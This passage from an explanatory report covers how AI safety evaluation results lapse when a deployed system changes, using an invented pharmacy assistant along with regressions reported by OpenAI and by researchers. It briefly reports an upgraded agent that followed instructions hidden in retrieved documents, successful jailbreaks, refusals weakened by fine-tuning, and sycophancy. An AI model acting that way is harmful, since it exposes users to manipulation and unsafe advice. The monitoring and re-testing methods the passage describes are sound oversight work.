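where $x_t$ is the number of failures on day $t$. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, here 6.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

An unchanged assistant would have five or more failures on about one day in twenty, so a single such day could easily be chance. Four such days out of five are much harder to explain by chance, and the alarm goes off on day 8. The pharmacy can set the alarm's limit by simulating many years in which nothing changes and raising the limit until false alarms are rare enough.

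### Attestation

All of these methods guess at the configuration from its answers. With *attestation*, the server's hardware provides evidence of what it is running. This needs a processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operator can't read or alter. It works roughly like this:

1. The server loads the model's weights and the serving software into the protected area.
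2. The hardware, and software it has already checked, compute digests of what was loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the digests, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, and compares the digests with those of the tested system.

Unlike a published digest, the signed statement can't simply be copied from the tested system, and the weights can still stay secret.

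Cai and colleagues built an endpoint of this kind with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip and measured how much the protection slowed it down.

| | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

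A busy provider would care most about the last row, where the 3% overhead is small. The overhead could differ for a model spread over many chips. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would not rely on special hardware, but they are far slower. Chauvin and colleagues cite one system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The prototype by Cai and colleagues covers model serving, not safety test results. A tester could cover both by also running the harness, dataset and grader in protected hardware. The signed statement would then contain their digests, the model's digest and the score, so anyone could check that the score came from that model and that test. If the grader is a hosted model, its provider would have to offer attestation too.

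Users still have to trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and keep its keys secret. They also have to trust whoever inspected the serving software, because a program that secretly forwards requests to another model can still have a valid signed digest. Cai and colleagues therefore want that software to be open source. Filters, routers and retrieval systems that run outside the protected area aren't covered. The provider also has to agree to all of this, whereas anyone with an account can send probes.

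### Attaching a drift audit to a paper

Researchers who publish results from a hosted model usually can't get attestation, and few will monitor the model for years afterwards. A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes that the conference require a small "drift-audit artifact" from papers whose main claims depend on such models. The artifact would contain a short set of probes, a machine-readable record of where the results came from, and a script that reruns the probes. A reader who gets different results could run the script to see whether the model has changed before concluding that the paper is wrong.

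The probes would check things that should stay the same, such as the format of an answer, whether the model calls a tool, and whether it refuses. Format checks can work well with very few probes. If a model has always returned bare code, a handful of answers with formatting marks around the code is a clear sign of change. A check like this would have caught the June 2023 change in how GPT-4 formatted code. Changes in refusal rate are harder to detect. With 50 probes, a rate of 98% would have to fall to roughly 82% for the script to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

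The pharmacy could publish a similar package with its safety claim. The package would contain 20 questions for which the assistant should call the drug-interaction database, 50 requests it should refuse, the system record and the script. It should also include the original answers, because once the provider retires Heron-3, nobody will be able to rerun the script on it.

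## Deciding what to test again after a change

The pharmacy might learn of a change from a failed probe or its provider's release notes, or it might have made the change itself. Its old results are still true of the old configuration, but the pharmacy has to work out which of them also apply to the new one, because repeating every test after every leaflet update would cost more than it could justify.

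| What changed | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may carry over, with an argument | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, including any fine-tuning | Every result that depends on the model's answers | Tests of the retriever, tools or filters on their own | All safety tests, including attacks |
| Precision | Rates measured at the old precision | Results well inside the limit, if a sample of the same questions gets nearly the same verdicts | A sample of every safety test, and all tests of unlearned knowledge |
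| System prompt | Rates for the product | Tests of the bare model | Product tests, including long conversations |
| Retrieval corpus | Results for questions that now retrieve different passages | Results for questions that retrieve the same passages | The affected questions, and new ones on new topics |
| Tool | Results for tasks that call it, or for all tasks if its description changed | Results for tasks that never call it, if only its code changed | Those tasks, and attempts to misuse any new permission |
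| Safeguard | Attack results and refusal rates for the product | Tests with safeguards off | Attacks, harmless requests and fallback |
| Grader | Comparisons with earlier scores | The stored answers | The grading, with the old and new graders |
| Dataset | Comparisons with earlier scores | Answers to unchanged questions | The old and new systems on the new questions |

Anyone who reuses a result after a change should give a reason that somebody else can check, such as that the question still retrieves the same passages. It isn't enough to say that the edit was small. A change to a tool's description affects more results than a change to its code because the model reads the description in every conversation, even when it doesn't call the tool.

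### Changes that pass alone and fail together

The table covers one change at a time, but changes often happen together. Suppose the pharmacy's new snapshot writes answers of about 500 tokens, up from 350, and in the same month somebody lowers the length limit from 600 tokens to 400. The assistant passes with either change alone, but with both, the limit cuts off the end of its answers, where the warning usually appears.

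*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023), an early study of model updates, tested how accurately five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, all now obsolete, labeled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Each model was tested with four prompts. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models with two of the prompts.

| | Prompt with two worked examples | Plain instruction after the comment |
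|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, September 2023 | 82.0% | 51.8% |

A developer who started at the top left would have gained 8.7 points by changing only the model and 1 point by changing only the prompt, but would have lost 21.5 points by changing both.

These figures are a poor measure of safety because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. But the figures do show that a prompt's effect can depend heavily on the model.

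Ma and colleagues treated each of the ten pairs of older and newer models as a possible update. Across two datasets and four prompts, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. In 55% of the updates, some prompts did better and others did worse on the same task. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose, at least one answer that had been right became wrong. In a dataset of discussions from the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the newly wrong answers. A moderator using the updated model would have missed more abuse. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing by *slice*, meaning a group of similar items, because single answers change too often and an overall average is too coarse.

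Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many to test. The pharmacy should test the combination it plans to release. If that combination fails, the pharmacy can undo the changes one at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt.

### Safety after fine-tuning and upgrades

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. It can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful, according to *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library for measuring and repairing this damage. The damage is in the fine-tuned copy, not in the model its developer released. If the pharmacy fine-tuned Heron-3 on its pharmacists' past answers, the provider's safety results would no longer cover the assistant's model, and the pharmacy would be best placed to test it.

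*Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports several checks of whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe by damaging it in general. In one run, fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Random weight changes of the same size moved the rate by 0.3 points or less, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the rise. In another experiment, fine-tuning clearly improved the model at the task it was being trained for, but the unsafe rate in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. A developer who tested only that task would have missed this increase. These checks were exploratory, and they all relied on another model to judge correctly which answers were unsafe.

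Moving to a provider's newer model can also reduce safety. *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, by Guangshuo Zang, an engineer at the testing company Promptfoo, describes a customer who upgraded an agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Zang reports that the agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% because the newer model followed instructions hidden in retrieved documents more literally. The fix was an output filter, tighter control of tools and a new system prompt. Promptfoo sells this kind of testing and Zang gives no sample size, so the case illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often upgrades cause trouble.

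Ford, Van Doren and Dix (*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, and attacks on them succeeded more often. Attacks succeeded less often against the newer Pixtral model and about as often against the newer Qwen model. The paper's figures for the size of the changes don't match the rates it gives for each model, so only the direction of the changes is usable.

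Upgrades can improve safety too. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. So an upgrade could improve a product's average result without improving its hardest cases, which is another reason to check each slice separately.

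### Comparing 1,000 prompts before and after

Suppose the pharmacy edits its system prompt and puts the same 1,000 prompts to the old and new versions.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 969 | 11 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 15 |

The old version failed 20 prompts and the new one failed 26, a rise of 0.6 percentage points. The 984 prompts on which both versions got the same verdict add nothing to the difference. If $b$ prompts went from pass to fail, $c$ went from fail to pass, and $n$ is the total, the rise and its standard error are

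$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{11-5}{1000} = 0.6\%, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.4\%$$

The 95% interval is $0.6 \pm 1.96 \times 0.4$, or about −0.2 to 1.4 points. Two separate sets of 1,000 prompts with the same failure rates would have given a wider interval, about −0.7 to 1.9.

The interval includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the edit is safe, because the interval also includes a rise of 1.4 points. If the pharmacy decided beforehand that it could accept a rise of less than 1 point, it hasn't shown that the new version meets that limit.

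Showing that requires a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The tester fixes the largest acceptable rise in advance, and the new version passes only if the whole interval is below it. Significance and non-inferiority are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| Prompts | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Rise in failures, with 95% interval | Significant rise? | Shown to be under 1 point? |
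|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 5 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | No | No |
| 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 110 | 50 | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the new version is definitely worse, but by an amount the pharmacy had agreed to accept.

Small tests often miss real increases, so a team that treats "not significant" as a pass has an incentive to test less. A non-inferiority test reverses that incentive. If the edit has no overall effect but 1.6% of verdicts still change, the pharmacy needs about 1,250 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If the true rise is 0.6 percentage points, it needs about 7,800.

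The limit should depend on how much harm it would allow. If the 1,000 prompts are all as hard as the pharmacists' own questions, which make up 5% of the assistant's 200,000 conversations a year, a rise of 1 percentage point in the rate of bad answers would mean about 100 more bad answers a year. If the prompts are a random sample of all conversations, the same rise would mean 2,000 more, and the pharmacy could no longer claim a rate of at most 0.30%.

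Small increases can also add up, even if each is within the limit. Five updates in a row could each raise the failure rate by 0.8 points, within a 1-point limit, but together raise it by 4 points. The pharmacy should therefore compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one just before it.

Some of the 16 changed verdicts may have nothing to do with the edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a study that finds misalignment rising from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. The rate more than doubles, but in 1,000 answers that would be an increase from four failures to nine, and two runs of an unchanged model can also differ. The interval for the overall rise allows for this randomness, but it doesn't show which of the 11 new failures the edit caused, so the pharmacy should run those prompts several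 more times on both versions.

### The self-harm regression in GPT-5.6

A clearer regression occurred in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports three tests of written conversations about self-harm. The table shows the percentage of responses that met OpenAI's policy.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
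|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with a simulated, adversarial user | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Standard test | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Test for under-18s | 98.2 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |

In the simulated conversations, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke the policy, three times the 3.3% rate of the model it replaced. The standard test's results barely changed, so OpenAI would have missed the regression if it had repeated only that test.

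Sol also did significantly worse on gore and disallowed sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI applied an extra safeguard outside the model. For gore, it pointed to added protections for users it believes are under 18. For self-harm, it relied on its experiment with live users, which had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the regression, and Sol still did better on the simulated conversations than the version ChatGPT had used in May. But the card reports no increase in the live experiment without giving a sample size or interval, so readers can't tell how large an increase the experiment could have missed. The pharmacy's 11 and 5 have the same weakness. The decision to release would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had stated in advance the largest increase it would accept.

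The card also uses "comparably" to mean that a difference wasn't statistically significant. On extremism, Sol scored 90.6% and its predecessor 94.3%, which OpenAI counts as comparable. All six models' scores in that row would fit a test of 53 conversations, with Sol failing five and its predecessor three. If the test was that small, Sol's true score could be about 14 points lower than its predecessor's without the test finding a significant difference.

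OpenAI didn't repeat every test for the August versions, and its reasons for carrying evidence over vary in strength:

| What OpenAI did | Its reason | How good the reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped one of three tests for the most severe biological risks | Two were already below the threshold, and a majority decides | Strong, if the majority rule is sound, because the third result could not change the verdict |
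| Ran cyber tests on near-final checkpoints | It added no new training meant to improve cyber skills afterwards | Fair, though other training can improve them as a side effect |
| Skipped tests of AI self-improvement | Sol was about as capable as the July version on several general tests | Weaker, because similar general scores can hide a gain in one skill |

On 7 October, fifteen days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI published a card for an update to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes the simulated mental health conversations and tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. A large developer can evidently repeat a broad set of tests within weeks.

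### What the law counts as a change

The main laws and codes use words such as "substantial" and "material", and attach different duties to them.

| Rule | Which change counts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
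| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, models with systemic risk | One that materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable | An updated model report, finished before release if the developer made the change deliberately |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | A transparency report, no later than the release |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | One outside the plan the agency has already authorised, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Usually a new submission to the agency |

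The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a provider needs to check the current date for its type of system. The pharmacy's assistant may not be high-risk.

The general-purpose code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. For a developer's most capable models, it also calls for an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Its test is the closest of the four to the approach in the change table, because it depends on whether the change weakens the argument for safety, not on how much of the model changed. Adding a new tool could meet this test even if the weights stayed the same.

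Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many other changes to a deployed system. It is also a poor guide to safety, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

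California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't define "substantially modified". But large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so readers can at least check a developer's decision against its own rule. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53, so it probably leaves developers similar room for judgement.

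The FDA allows a manufacturer to get changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In that guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the effects of their planned changes both individually and together, which would cover a case like the length limit and the longer answers.

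### Three triggers for disclosure and testing

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms like "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of prompts moves past a calibrated threshold | Updated documentation |
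| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the biggest improvement on current law because it covers changes outside the model's weights and doesn't require anyone to judge how important they are. It would have required Anthropic to disclose the 25-word limit when adding it to Claude Code's system prompt.

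However, disclosure alone wouldn't have revealed that the limit made Claude Code worse. The capability trigger can reveal this only if somebody runs the tests, and a provider has little reason to run them after a small prompt edit. It would work better to combine the two, so that any component change requires a short, fixed set of safety tests and a bad result requires the full evaluation.

The proposal leaves open where to set the thresholds and which behaviours matter. As with fixed probes, providers may tune their systems to the reference questions, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving trusted outsiders private ones. The triggers suit hosted models best, because anyone can modify a downloadable model and there may be no single provider to make the disclosure.

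### When a fix can't wait

Re-testing can cause harm by delaying a fix. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. On a test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI published these evaluations on 27 October, so a rule that blocked the update until then would have left ChatGPT's users with the older model for 24 more days.

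The gap was smaller in ordinary use than in those scores, since OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. A few other scores fell slightly, including factual accuracy, which went from 46% to 44%. A rule against any regression could have blocked a very large improvement because of a small loss.

Suppose a fault makes the pharmacy's assistant give dangerous advice in 2% of its roughly 550 conversations a day, or 11 a day. If the pharmacy tests a fix for two days before releasing it, the assistant will give 22 more dangerous answers in the meantime. If one hurried fix in twenty introduces a new fault that is just as bad and takes a week to notice, hurrying leads to $0.05 \times 7 \times 11 \approx 4$ dangerous answers on average, so the pharmacy should release the fix at once. But if the new fault could be ten times as bad, the expected harm is equivalent to about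 39 such answers, and the pharmacy should wait the two days.

The objection that users care about how a system behaves, not whether its files match, is mostly right. Deleting a comma changes the system identifier, but nobody should have to repeat a year's testing because of it. A non-inferiority test can show that two versions behave similarly enough, but only for the behaviour it measures. GPT-4o's April 2025 update could have passed one, because none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Identical parts support a wider conclusion, since they should behave the same even in ways nobody thought to test.

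The pharmacy can deal with both objections by matching the amount of testing to the change:

| Type of change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as the monthly leaflets | Questions whose passages changed, plus 50 fixed refusal probes | The usual weekly probes |
| Moderate, such as a new rule in the prompt or filter | 1,250 prompts on the old and new versions, with a limit fixed in advance, plus long conversations | 5% of customers for a week, then everyone |
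| Major, such as a new snapshot or fine-tuning | All safety tests, including attacks | 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, with a new random sample for the claim |
| Emergency fix for harm that is already happening | Questions about the fault, plus the refusal probes | The tests for a moderate or major change, by a published date |

The pharmacy should write these rules before it needs them, including who can declare an emergency. Otherwise a team in a hurry will be tempted to call every change routine or every deadline an emergency. A routine change should also move up a level if it is made alongside other changes or if its short test gives a surprising result.

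A staged release limits how many people a bad version reaches, but it is a weak test. Five per cent of the pharmacy's customers have about 190 conversations in a week. If none of them contains dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%, more than five times the limit in the pharmacy's claim. Staging will catch an assistant that has started giving dangerous advice to one customer in twenty, but it can't replace the tests before release.

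Staging also works only if the pharmacy can quickly go back to the old build. It needs to keep that build, practise restoring it, and check that the restored system has the old identifier. The pharmacy can't go back if the provider has retired the old snapshot. Going back can also be dangerous, because if the new build corrected a dose in a leaflet, restoring the old one brings back the mistake. Restoring only the old prompt and keeping the new leaflets avoids this, but that combination may be untested.

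For an emergency fix, the pharmacy can publish a provisional claim that covers only what it has checked so far. In this invented example, a filter has been letting through advice to double missed doses:

> The pharmacy replaced configuration `6fa1c358` with `b40e92d7` on 3 March 2027 (UTC) to stop the system from advising people to double their dose after missing one. The new configuration gave no such advice on 60 test questions and refused all 50 refusal probes. The pharmacy has not repeated its other safety tests, and its earlier claim of at most 0.30% does not cover the new configuration. The claim for `b40e92d7` is provisional and expires on 10 March 2027.

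Going back to `6fa1c358` would restore the fault. If the tests aren't finished by 10 March, the pharmacy could instead have a pharmacist check every answer about missed doses, or decline to answer those questions, until it has the results.
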